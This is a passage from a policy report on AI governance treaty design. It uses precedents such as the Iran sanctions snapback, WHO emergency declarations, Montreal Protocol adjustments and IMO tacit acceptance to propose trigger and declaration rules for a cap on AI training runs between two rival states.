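The Committee's 2010 guidance ties the buffer to the *credit-to-GDP gap*, the ratio of private borrowing to national income minus that ratio's long-term trend. While the gap is below 2 percentage points, the suggested buffer is zero. It then rises in a straight line to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points, so a gap of 6 points suggests 1.25%. Cuts in the buffer take effect immediately, but banks get up to a year to raise the capital for an increase, so the Committee wanted the gap to pass 2 points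 two to three years before a crisis.

National regulators calculate and publish the gap, but they may choose a different buffer rate from the one it implies if they explain why. The Committee had found that the gap is often a poor sign of when to release the buffer. If national income collapses, the ratio of borrowing to income rises, and a mechanical rule could require more capital during a slump. The Bank of England used its discretion to raise the buffer in 2017, although the British gap was well below zero, and to cut it to zero in March 2020, when the pandemic struck.

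One part of the system does bind other countries. When one country's regulator decides to raise its buffer, regulators elsewhere must apply the same rate, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' lending in that country.

A and B trust each other less than bank regulators do, and their commitments would be weak if either state could explain away a reading. They could still allow more judgement where a false alarm would do more harm. Preparation for the cap could start automatically at 20 hours, because unneeded inspectors cost little. At 95 hours, where a mistake would halt new training runs in both countries, they might allow a short, limited review, though any review gives the state that is ahead a chance to delay.

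## Deciding who declares that a trigger has been reached

A and B's cap on training runs is due to take effect when a joint test measures the best model at 95 hours. Someone has to declare that this has happened, and whoever does so can speed up, delay or prevent the cap. The two states can choose from five arrangements for making the declaration.

| What starts the step | Who can block it | Who can abuse it | Speed |
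|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reading | Nobody, once there is a reading | Whoever controls the measurement | Days |
| A finding by an expert panel | Most of the experts, or a state that keeps seats empty | Governments that pick the experts | Weeks or months |
| A vote to act | Any state with a veto | A state that sells its consent | No limit |
| A notice that stands unless a vote stops it | Only enough states to win the vote | A state that complains without cause | Set by a clock |
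| A declaration by any one party | Nobody | Any party | Immediate |

An automatic trigger leaves the least room for politics, but someone must still issue the order, and choosing the wrong person can invalidate the scheme. In 1986, the US Supreme Court struck down automatic budget cuts because they depended on an official whom Congress could remove. Letting one party declare the trigger is quickest, but it suits only mild obligations. The planned US-Chinese incident channel has no published threshold, so each government is left to decide what to report.

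Diplomacy usually relies on a vote to act, which is also the easiest method to block. In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, referred Iran to the Security Council for breaching its nuclear obligations. According to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*, observers saw the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any sanctions.

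A and B cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote because they are the only two voters. Either can block the cap if both must agree to impose it, and either can impose it if both must agree to stop it. They need a third voter or a reading that triggers the cap without a vote.

### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The Security Council has 15 members, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If Iran broke the deal, a normal vote to restore sanctions could fail on a single Russian or Chinese veto. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore turned the question round. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the steps:

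1. A participant in the deal takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Council that it believes Iran is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. This starts a 30-day clock.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to *continue* the relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
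4. If the Council has not adopted that resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions apply again.

A veto in step 3 brings the sanctions back. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", according to Sievers and Daws (2021) in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a page of updates to their handbook on Council procedure. They add that the resolution would also fail if it got too few votes, which gives the ten elected members a say.

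Reversing the vote makes needed sanctions more likely to return, but it also makes unjustified sanctions harder to stop. Suppose each of five veto holders judges a case correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, and ignore the elected members. When sanctions are needed, a vote to impose them avoids a veto only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Under the reversed vote, needed sanctions fail to return only if all five are wrong, about once in 3,000 cases. But if a participant complains without good reason, the Council stops the sanctions only 33% of the time. Real governments vote with their allies more than on the merits, which makes a veto more likely under either rule.

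The United States was the first to try the snapback mechanism, in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. In a letter to the Council, it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and so gave it "a fixed right to initiate snapback" (United Nations, 2020). Most other members replied that it had stopped being a participant when it left. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other country applied them.

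France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known together as the E3, sent their own notice on 28 August 2025. They stated that they were acting "individually" (E3, 2025), so a successful challenge to one country's notification would have left the other two in place. They cited Iran's stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to extend the resolution if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but said that Iran had not taken up the offer.

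On 19 September the resolution to continue the relief got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). It needed nine votes to pass, so the vetoes made no difference. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned when the 30 days ran out, at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

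Russia's representative had already told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia, China and Iran made three main arguments, none of which depends on how much uranium Iran had:

- The Europeans had broken their own promises under the deal and so lost the right to complain.
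- They had not finished the dispute procedure. They had opened it in January 2020, and the participants then extended its time limit indefinitely.
- Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the UN sanctions for good.

Iran denied any breach. China's delegate said that Iran had scaled back its compliance but blamed the American withdrawal, so agreement on the facts would not have ended the dispute.

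The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force and has put the sanctions committee's website and its list of sanctioned people and firms back online. Russia and China have since been able to block the steps that needed a new decision. The Council appoints the committee's chair and the members of the panel of experts by consensus. The two states rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The committee could not work without a chair. On 17 September 2026 the two states vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which ended the panel before it had ever met.

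The quarrel also spread to the Council's committees. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported in August that the Council had still not agreed on who would lead them that year. Russia and China repeatedly objected even to meetings about Iran, and lost each vote 11 to two. Iran maintained in a letter of 2 December, quoted in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, that no part of the resolution has any legal effect.

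Inspectors have also lost access, though that began before the notice, when the IAEA withdrew them in June 2025 after military strikes on Iran. In October 2026 the IAEA's head told the Council that Iran had still not let the agency verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, and a veto could not stop the old sanctions from returning. But two permanent members treat those sanctions as void, and nobody monitors violations for the UN. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) suggests that willing states could set up their own monitoring team, as some did after a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea sanctions in 2024. A and B would have no such group of states to do this for them.

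The World Trade Organization has had a similar problem. Its members must accept a ruling on a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But appointing appeal judges takes consensus, so the United States was able to stop appeals by blocking new appointments. The appeal court has not functioned since December 2019.

### Emergency declarations at the World Health Organization

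Under the International Health Regulations, binding rules that states adopted in 2005, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) alone decides whether an outbreak is a *public health emergency of international concern*. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General must consider the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts but does not have to follow it.

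The Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak on 1 August 2018. The committee met in October 2018 and in April and June 2019, and advised against a declaration each time, although by June the virus had reached Uganda. Members agreed that the region faced an emergency, but feared that a declaration would lead other countries to close borders and hamper the response. In July a patient reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. The committee then changed its advice, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 17 July 2019, 350 days after the outbreak was announced and after nearly 1,700 people had died.

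Those experts were judging both whether the outbreak met the definition and whether saying so would help. The second question gave them a reason to say no for months after many outside specialists thought the outbreak met the definition.

With COVID-19 the committee was quicker but divided. When it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, about half the members thought a declaration premature, since few cases had appeared outside China. The Director-General waited until the committee met again on 30 January, then declared an emergency. By then confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because testing had expanded. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox even though nine members opposed it and only six supported it.

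States amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in most countries in September 2025. They added a higher level, the *pandemic emergency*, for a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- It is spreading widely across several countries, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or threatens to.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or threatens to.
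- It requires rapid and fair international action that involves the whole of government and society.

None of the conditions includes a numerical threshold. The Director-General still decides, with the committee's advice. Some COVID-19 experts had asked for an intermediate alert below the full emergency, which would have given a divided committee something to agree on, but the states did not adopt one.

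The largest recent change was in how the Director-General used a power he already had. On 17 May 2026 he declared an emergency over Ebola in the Congo and Uganda after consulting their health ministers, but determined that it was not a pandemic emergency. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee. The committee met two days later to advise on what states should do (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The regulations allow the declaration to come first if the affected state agrees. If it does not agree within 48 hours, the committee has to meet before an emergency can be declared.

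| | Iran snapback | WHO emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 30 days from the notice, or up to 65 with the dispute stage | 350 days for Ebola in 2019; 30 days for COVID-19 after China reported the first cases |
| Discretion | Any participant decides whether to complain; after that the clock runs | One official decides, case by case |
| What follows | Binding sanctions | Advice that states may ignore |
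| Legitimacy | Two permanent members reject the result | Critics attack the timing, but states seldom deny that a declaration is valid |

States accept WHO's declarations more easily partly because the declarations oblige them to do little. In early 2020 many governments restricted travel from China against WHO's advice, and they did not need to challenge the declaration to do so. A cap on training runs would be much more like the sanctions. A government that disliked the cap would look for a flaw in the procedure, so A and B have to settle the procedural questions before a dispute arises.

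### A declaration rule for A and B

The earlier steps can follow the reading alone, since a mistake there costs little. For the cap itself, A and B could agree on this rule:

1. *Reading.* The joint team gives both governments its result and the raw data on the same day, which counts as day 0.
2. *Panel.* Five experts decide whether the team followed the agreed test method and whether the result reaches the trigger. Each state names two, and the chair comes from a third country, drawn by lot from a list that both approved when they signed. The experts may not consider whether a cap would be wise.
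3. *Deadline and default.* The panel has until day 14. Unless at least three experts have found the reading invalid by then, the cap takes effect. An empty seat or an abstention does not stop the clock.
4. *Challenge.* Either state may then demand two new readings with fresh tasks, to be completed by day 74. The cap stays in force meanwhile and ends at once if both readings fall below the trigger.
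5. *Standing.* A state keeps its rights under the rule until it formally withdraws. An accusation that it has broken another promise goes to a separate procedure.

The default follows from the rule for weighing false alarms against missed signals. If the experts are evenly split, the chance that the cap is needed is perhaps one half, so acting is the better choice whenever a missed signal would do more harm than a false alarm. A state that thinks a false alarm would do more harm would want the default reversed, and should say so before it signs.

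The challenge limits a needless cap to 60 days. With the error rates used earlier (10% false alarms, 80% of real crossings detected), both new readings would fall below the trigger after 81% of false alarms (0.9²) and 4% of real crossings (0.2²). These figures assume that the errors are independent, which is why the tasks have to be fresh.

The 14 days count as lead time, so if the time horizon doubles every four months, the trigger has to drop from 95 hours to about 88. A 65-day procedure, as slow as the full snapback, would require a trigger of about 66 hours.

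The rule favours the state that is behind. If B trails A, B gains from a cap and may tell its two experts to uphold any reading, however poor. A will tell its experts to reject any reading, however good, so the chair will often decide alone. The states should therefore choose the names on the list with more care than anything else in the rule, and pay each chair in advance for a fixed term that neither state can cut short. They should also appoint and fund the inspectors before the trigger is reached. Anything left for a joint decision afterwards gives the unwilling state a veto, as the empty seats on the Iran panel did.

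Their backup trigger also needs fixing. A and B had agreed that an intrusion by an AI system would start joint testing only if both states confirmed it, so the state responsible could block the testing by saying nothing. Instead, the victim could send the panel a notice with its evidence, and the accused state would have seven days to hand over its records. If it refused, the notice would stand and joint testing would begin. If it complied, testing would begin only if three experts found the intrusion proven, because B might invent an intrusion to get a look at A's best models. In that case the accuser has the burden of proof, whereas a reading by the joint team stands until somebody disproves it.

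## Writing the escalation into treaty law

The declaration rule helps only if the cap is already law when the panel's 14 days run out, and treaties are slow to change. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it, so a party that does nothing keeps its old obligations.

Suppose A and B negotiated the cap only after a model had reached 95 hours, and their parliaments ratified it two years later. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double six times in those two years and reach about 6,000 hours, roughly three years of full-time work for one person.

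Negotiators can shorten the wait by letting the parties vote to change a treaty's numbers, counting silence as consent, allowing reluctant states to opt out, or giving a smaller body the power to make changes.

### Changing the numbers by vote

In the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten the limits by *adjustment*, a change that binds every party without new ratification:

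1. The treaty's secretariat sends a proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by two thirds of those present and voting. The two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
3. The UN, which keeps the treaty's records, notifies every party. Six months later the adjustment takes effect, unless the parties chose another date.

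According to the article's text in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, adjustments are "binding on all Parties", so they bind even a state that voted against them. The original rule gave large consumers more weight by requiring the two thirds to account for at least half of all consumption. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, replaced that requirement with the two separate majorities.

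Some adjustments change only a number. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on a family of CFC substitutes.

The parties first used this power on CFCs. The table shows the limits for developed countries, as cuts from 1986 levels. Developing countries had about ten years longer.

| Agreed in | Cuts | Full phase-out |
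|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

Within five years, the parties replaced a 50% cut in CFCs due by 1998 with a complete phase-out due by 1996. They relied on Article 6, under which expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The 1989 panels found that the 1987 cuts would not stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and that industry could replace most uses of CFCs. By 1991 scientists had also found ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. None of these findings changed a limit automatically. Governments considered them and then adopted adjustments by consensus.

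Adjustments can change only the amounts, dates and ozone-depletion ratings for chemicals that the treaty already lists. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each state has to ratify. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the US Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added several chemicals, took effect in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it.

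The parties had the same problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies adopted as substitutes for CFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone but warm the climate, and the protocol did not cover them. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to amend it to cover them. The amendment took effect in 2019, but the US Senate did not approve it until September 2022.

A and B would repeat this if their cap covered only the main training run. Developers could move the work into further training or let models compute for longer when they answer, and the cap would cover neither.

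### A cut that needed no vote

The parties made all these adjustments after seeing the evidence, but the halving of CFCs in the 1987 text needed no later vote. It was due in mid-1998 "unless the Parties decide otherwise", which would have taken two thirds of the votes, cast by states with at least two thirds of total consumption. States that accounted for more than a third of consumption could therefore have kept the cut in place. The Security Council also required a vote to stop the escalation, rather than to start it, in its 2015 resolution on Iran.

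Nobody knows whether a determined attempt to stop the halving would have succeeded, because the parties replaced it with stricter limits long before 1998. The halving also depended on a date, whereas A and B's steps depend on a measurement.

Still, A and B need this design because, with only two voters, either can block a vote. If they left the cap to an adjustment vote, the state that was ahead could see the same test result as its rival and still vote no. If the step were already in the treaty, that state would have to break a promise to avoid the cap.

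### Why ozone may be a flattering model

The Montreal Protocol worked partly because of conditions that AI does not share. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and one American firm, DuPont, made about a quarter. The same companies could make the substitutes, so a ban gave them a new market to replace the one they lost. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, before any government had required it to.

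Countries also had financial reasons to join the treaty. The parties had to ban CFC imports from non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. American officials had calculated that their country would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. Illegal production of CFC-11 was later discovered in eastern China, but no government thought its security depended on refrigerants.

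AI resembles CFCs in that few companies build frontier models and few make the chips. A and B could also copy the trade measures by refusing to sell advanced chips to states that do not join. But no substitute gives a company a frontier model's abilities without the dangers those abilities create, and A and B are rivals for the advantage that the cap would limit. The ozone case is good evidence that adjustments are fast and legally workable, but much weaker evidence about whether states would adopt one that hurt them.

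### Counting silence as consent

Governments had to solve the ratification problem in shipping because ships' equipment changes faster than parliaments act. Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), two thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force.

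The 1974 version introduced *tacit acceptance*, under which a change takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. Article VIII, as reproduced by the legal database i-law, normally gives governments two years to object to a technical change. Two thirds of those voting can set a different period of at least one year. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline for every party except those that objected.

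In a case published by the UK government (2020), governments had until 1 July 2015 to object to new rules on life-saving equipment, which were to take effect on 1 January 2016. Changes to the convention's articles and first chapter, however, bind only the governments that accept them, under the text reprinted in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*. States were willing to treat silence as consent for technical rules but kept the requirement of explicit acceptance for changes to the convention's basic terms.

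The tonnage threshold also gives a few governments a lot of power. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two fifths of the world's shipping, so they would need little help to block a change.

With tacit acceptance, A and B would not need a second parliamentary approval, but either could still veto the escalation, because one objector out of two parties exceeds the one-third threshold for blocking it.

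### The shipping dispute of 2025 and 2026

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, tried to use tacit acceptance for a much larger change than usual. Its *net-zero framework* would limit the greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. It planned to add the framework to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, whose tacit procedure takes at least 16 months from adoption to entry into force. Governments approved the draft in April 2025 and met again in October to decide whether to adopt it.

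Governments then began to dispute the procedure too. MARPOL lets them require explicit acceptance instead when they adopt a change. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed doing so, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, reported that this challenge "crystallised the divide amongst the delegates".

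According to BIMCO, an association of shipping companies, the drafters had assumed tacit acceptance and written fixed dates into the rules, with the first year of monitoring due to start on 1 January 2028 (*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting*, 2025). Explicit acceptance would have made the start date uncertain and probably much later, if the rules took effect at all. BIMCO could not rule out that some requirements would then apply retroactively.

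Governments never voted on the procedure because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49 (The Maritime Executive, *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework*). Supporters had already begun to doubt that they could win by a convincing margin, and states with more than half of the world's tonnage could have objected after a narrow win.

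Positions had shifted since April. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* reports that 127 delegations took part in the October vote, up from 103 in April. China and India voted to postpone, while Japan and South Korea, which had supported the framework, abstained. According to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), the United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee. The vote counts are not enough to separate the effect of the threats from that of honest doubts about the cost.

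In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The framework survived the spring session, where governments also adopted a new zone of stricter air pollution limits in the northeast Atlantic. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports that the zone will enter into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months after the session. The zone had been part of the package that stalled in October, and governments were able to adopt it through the ordinary procedure once they had separated it from the carbon charge.

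The framework did not get that far. Shortly before the next session, several delegations argued that MARPOL's air pollution annex does not cover mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that the parties could decide to use the annex for that purpose. The adoption meeting planned for 4 December did not take place.

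Governments instead approved an outline for a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that two of the main changes are a single emissions limit that would split in two at an unspecified later date, and an option for companies to invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Negotiators will return to the text in April 2027, and MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports another key meeting that October.

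IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that deciding at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because governments that lose a vote still have to enforce the result on their own ships. But island states that already saw the framework as a compromise have lost at least another year.

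Tacit acceptance speeds up a change only after governments have adopted it. Opponents who expect to lose under the fast procedure will fight over whether it applies. A and B can prevent that by settling the procedure and the scope of the cap when they sign. They should also count time from the test result rather than from calendar dates, which a delay can make useless.

### Opting out

Under the 1946 whaling convention, members can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A change takes effect after 90 days, but a state that objects within that time is exempt. In 1982 the members voted to reduce commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but Norway kept its objection and still hunts whales commercially. Japan left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

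Amendments to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations similarly bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time. In July 2025, the United States rejected the amendments that had added the "pandemic emergency" alert level.

Opt-outs make agreement easier because a government can let a change pass without being bound by it. They suit treaties with many members, where the others' compliance still helps. For example, whales gained from the moratorium even though Norway kept hunting. In a treaty between A and B, if one opted out, the other would be the only state bound by the cap, which neither would accept.

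### Giving a smaller body the power to change a number

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the law's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk when better algorithms or more efficient hardware mean that the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time.

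EU law allows this kind of delegation only for the "non-essential" parts of a law. The Commission can move the threshold, but it could not turn a duty to assess risks into a ban on training this way. A and B could make the same distinction by settling in the treaty whether there is a cap and letting a technical body lower it within limits their parliaments have approved.

The EU can delegate more easily than A and B because its members already share a parliament and a court. The closest equivalent between rival states is the emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft, which still needs both states' approval after 30 days.

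### Whether the new limit is law at home

A change can bind a state internationally and still have no effect on a company inside it. The leading American case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 2006. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone.

In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted an adjustment requiring developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 they agreed that the United States had critical uses for 8,942 metric tons. They authorised 7,659 tons of new production and expected the rest to come from existing stocks. They also agreed that each country should take its stocks into account and do everything technically and economically feasible to reduce its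 needs.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had ignored the conditions, since American stocks seemed at least as large as the year's critical uses. The court ruled against the group because the parties' later decisions were "not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". The judges reasoned that if the Senate approved a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and officials of the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American law had changed.

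The court added that treating such decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body or let others amend a treaty without the Senate. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, noted that commentators were quick to take up that suggestion. But the court did not decide the constitutional question, and one judge wrote separately to stress how narrow the ruling was.

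The ruling also did not cover adjustments, and both sides agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments. When Congress wrote the protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it accepted future adjustments in advance by defining the protocol to include any that the parties adopted. Congress could also limit that acceptance. After the 1997 adjustment, it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the protocol's schedule as of 21 October 1998, so any later tightening would have needed a new act of Congress.

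Two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, and the Senate approved the protocol in 1988. Adjustments to the protocol do not need another Senate vote, but amendments such as Kigali's do. If A had a similar constitution, a cap that the two governments agreed on later would need a new Senate vote, whereas a cap already in the text would not.

A step that depends on a fact is also easier to defend under American law. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the president to reimpose duties on certain imports when he found that the exporting country was treating American goods unfairly. Congress had made the rule, and the president only determined whether its condition was met. A cap that starts at an agreed time horizon fits that pattern, though the case did not involve a finding by foreign experts. A's law should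 therefore have A's own president issue the order once the panel's deadline has passed.

### A clause for A and B

How much A and B can leave for later depends on speed. The table compares how long some of these routes take with how much cheaper training becomes in that time, under the report's slow and fast scenarios.

| Route | Time from decision to effect | Fall in compute needed, slow scenario | Fall in compute needed, fast scenario |
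|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling limits | 90 days | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| AI Act threshold | 3 to 6 months | 1.3- to 1.7-fold | 1.6- to 2.4-fold |
| Ozone adjustments of 1990 | 8 months | 2.1-fold | 3.3-fold |
| MARPOL change by tacit acceptance | 16 months | 4.3-fold | 11-fold |
| Ozone amendment of 1990 | 25 months | 10-fold | 42-fold |

A and B's cap starts at a tenth of the compute that a 160-hour model needs. In the fast scenario, a change on MARPOL's timetable would arrive after that whole margin had gone. The cap therefore has to fall without a new decision each time. A and B could write:

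1. *Consent.* By ratifying, each party accepts the duties in Annex 1 (incident reports), Annex 2 (joint testing) and Annex 3 (the cap on training runs).
2. *Start.* Annex 1 applies from entry into force. Annex 2 applies once a joint test reads 34 hours or the panel upholds a notice of intrusion. Annex 3 applies once a reading of 88 hours stands under the declaration rule.
3. *No second consent.* No step needs another signature, ratification or vote, and neither party may opt out of a step.
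4. *The cap.* The cap is 10²⁵ FLOP. Every six months the joint team estimates how much less compute developers need to train an equally capable model, and the cap falls by the same factor unless both parties reject the estimate. It may not fall below 10²⁴ FLOP without a new ratification.
5. *Coverage.* The cap counts all computation that a developer uses to train or improve a model, by whatever method.
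6. *National law.* The agreement enters into force when each party has passed a law that lets its officials enforce every annex from the day it applies.

The 88 hours in the second paragraph allow for the panel's 14 days. The fourth paragraph roughly doubles the life of the cap. On the earlier map, a fixed cap stopped working after 15 months in the fast scenario and 25 in the slow one. If the estimates are right, a cap that can fall tenfold before it reaches its floor lasts about 31 and 50 months respectively.

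| Obstacle | How the clause deals with it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification takes years | Parliaments consent before the trigger | They must approve a cap without knowing its date |
| One state votes no | Nobody votes on whether a step starts | The states may fight over the test result instead |
| Opponents dispute the procedure, as at the IMO | The treaty fixes the procedure and the scope | Lawyers can still argue over what "improve a model" means |
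| Delay overtakes the dates in the text | Every step counts from a reading | None, unless testing stops |
| A state opts out, as Norway did on whaling | The treaty forbids it | A state can still leave, as Japan did |
| National courts ignore later decisions | National law covers every step in advance | A later parliament can repeal that law |
| Developers switch to methods the treaty does not list | The cap covers all training | Compute that models use to answer questions needs an amendment |

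The clause makes the first ratification much harder. In the US Senate, 34 of the 100 members could block it. If A's parliament will approve only the first two annexes, the cap will need new consent after the 88-hour reading, when the state that is ahead has the most to lose. In that case, A and B should at least ask for the law that lets inspectors count chips, since that work takes longest and does not commit either state to a cap.

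## Choosing between scheduled reviews and event triggers

Under A and B's clause, each step waits for an *event trigger* (a test result or a confirmed intrusion). Many treaties instead use a *scheduled review*, in which governments meet on fixed dates to decide whether to do more.

| | Scheduled review | Event trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Governments wait for the date and then have to strike a bargain | The step starts once someone has confirmed the event |
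| Predictability | Everyone knows the date and nobody knows the outcome | Everyone knows the outcome and nobody knows the date |
| Cost of bargaining | Lower at the start, but it recurs at every review | High at the start, then mostly limited to disputes over readings |
| Politics of the day | An election or a war can decide the result | Politics cannot move the level, but it can sour the reading |

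### Why states like agreements that end

Governments often prefer temporary agreements, even though a promise with no end date looks more credible. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explained this preference as insurance. Suppose a treaty brings two states a joint gain of 4 a year, but neither knows in advance which of them will gain 10 a year and which will lose 6. Each outcome is equally likely. Over 20 years, a state ends up with either 200 or −120. If the treaty instead ends after five years and the two agree to split the gain equally from then on, the state ends up with 80 or 0, less the cost of the second negotiation. Before that cost, the average is 40 in both cases, but the short treaty removes the risk of losing 120.

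Koremenos predicted from this logic that states would choose a limited duration more often when they are more uncertain or more risk-averse, and less often when renegotiating costs more. All three predictions held up strongly in a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Her later book, *The Continent of International Law*, reports that over 80% of the economic agreements in the sample had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones.

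Other scholars think uncertainty is only part of the explanation. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the laws and institutions already in place when states negotiate also shape how long a treaty lasts. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* adds that a state that expects to grow stronger makes a concession when it accepts clauses that make leaving harder. If A expects to pull ahead of B, A will want a short cap and B will want a long one.

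Koremenos's argument gives A's parliament a reason to insist on an end date. It gives less reason to rely on reviews alone, because an end date works as insurance only if both sides agree to a fairer split when the first term ends. If A gained a large lead in those five years, it might refuse any new limit.

### The Paris Agreement: a new pledge every five years

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the largest attempt to tighten obligations on a fixed schedule. Every five years each party submits a climate pledge, which should go further than its last one and reflect its highest possible ambition. The parties also assess their collective progress every five years, in a *global stocktake* meant to inform the next pledges. Supporters hope for a *ratchet effect*, in which each round of pledges is stronger than the last. But nobody can order a government to pledge more, or penalise it for missing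 its target.

The Paris Agreement's first stocktake ended in 2023. Pledges with 2035 targets were due on 10 February 2025, because the parties had decided to submit them at least nine to twelve months before the relevant session (UNFCCC's *Message to parties and observers NDC synthesis report update*). IISD reported that 15 of 195 parties met the deadline (*15 of 195 parties to Paris Agreement meet deadline*, 2025), while Carbon Brief counted 13 (*95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, 2025).

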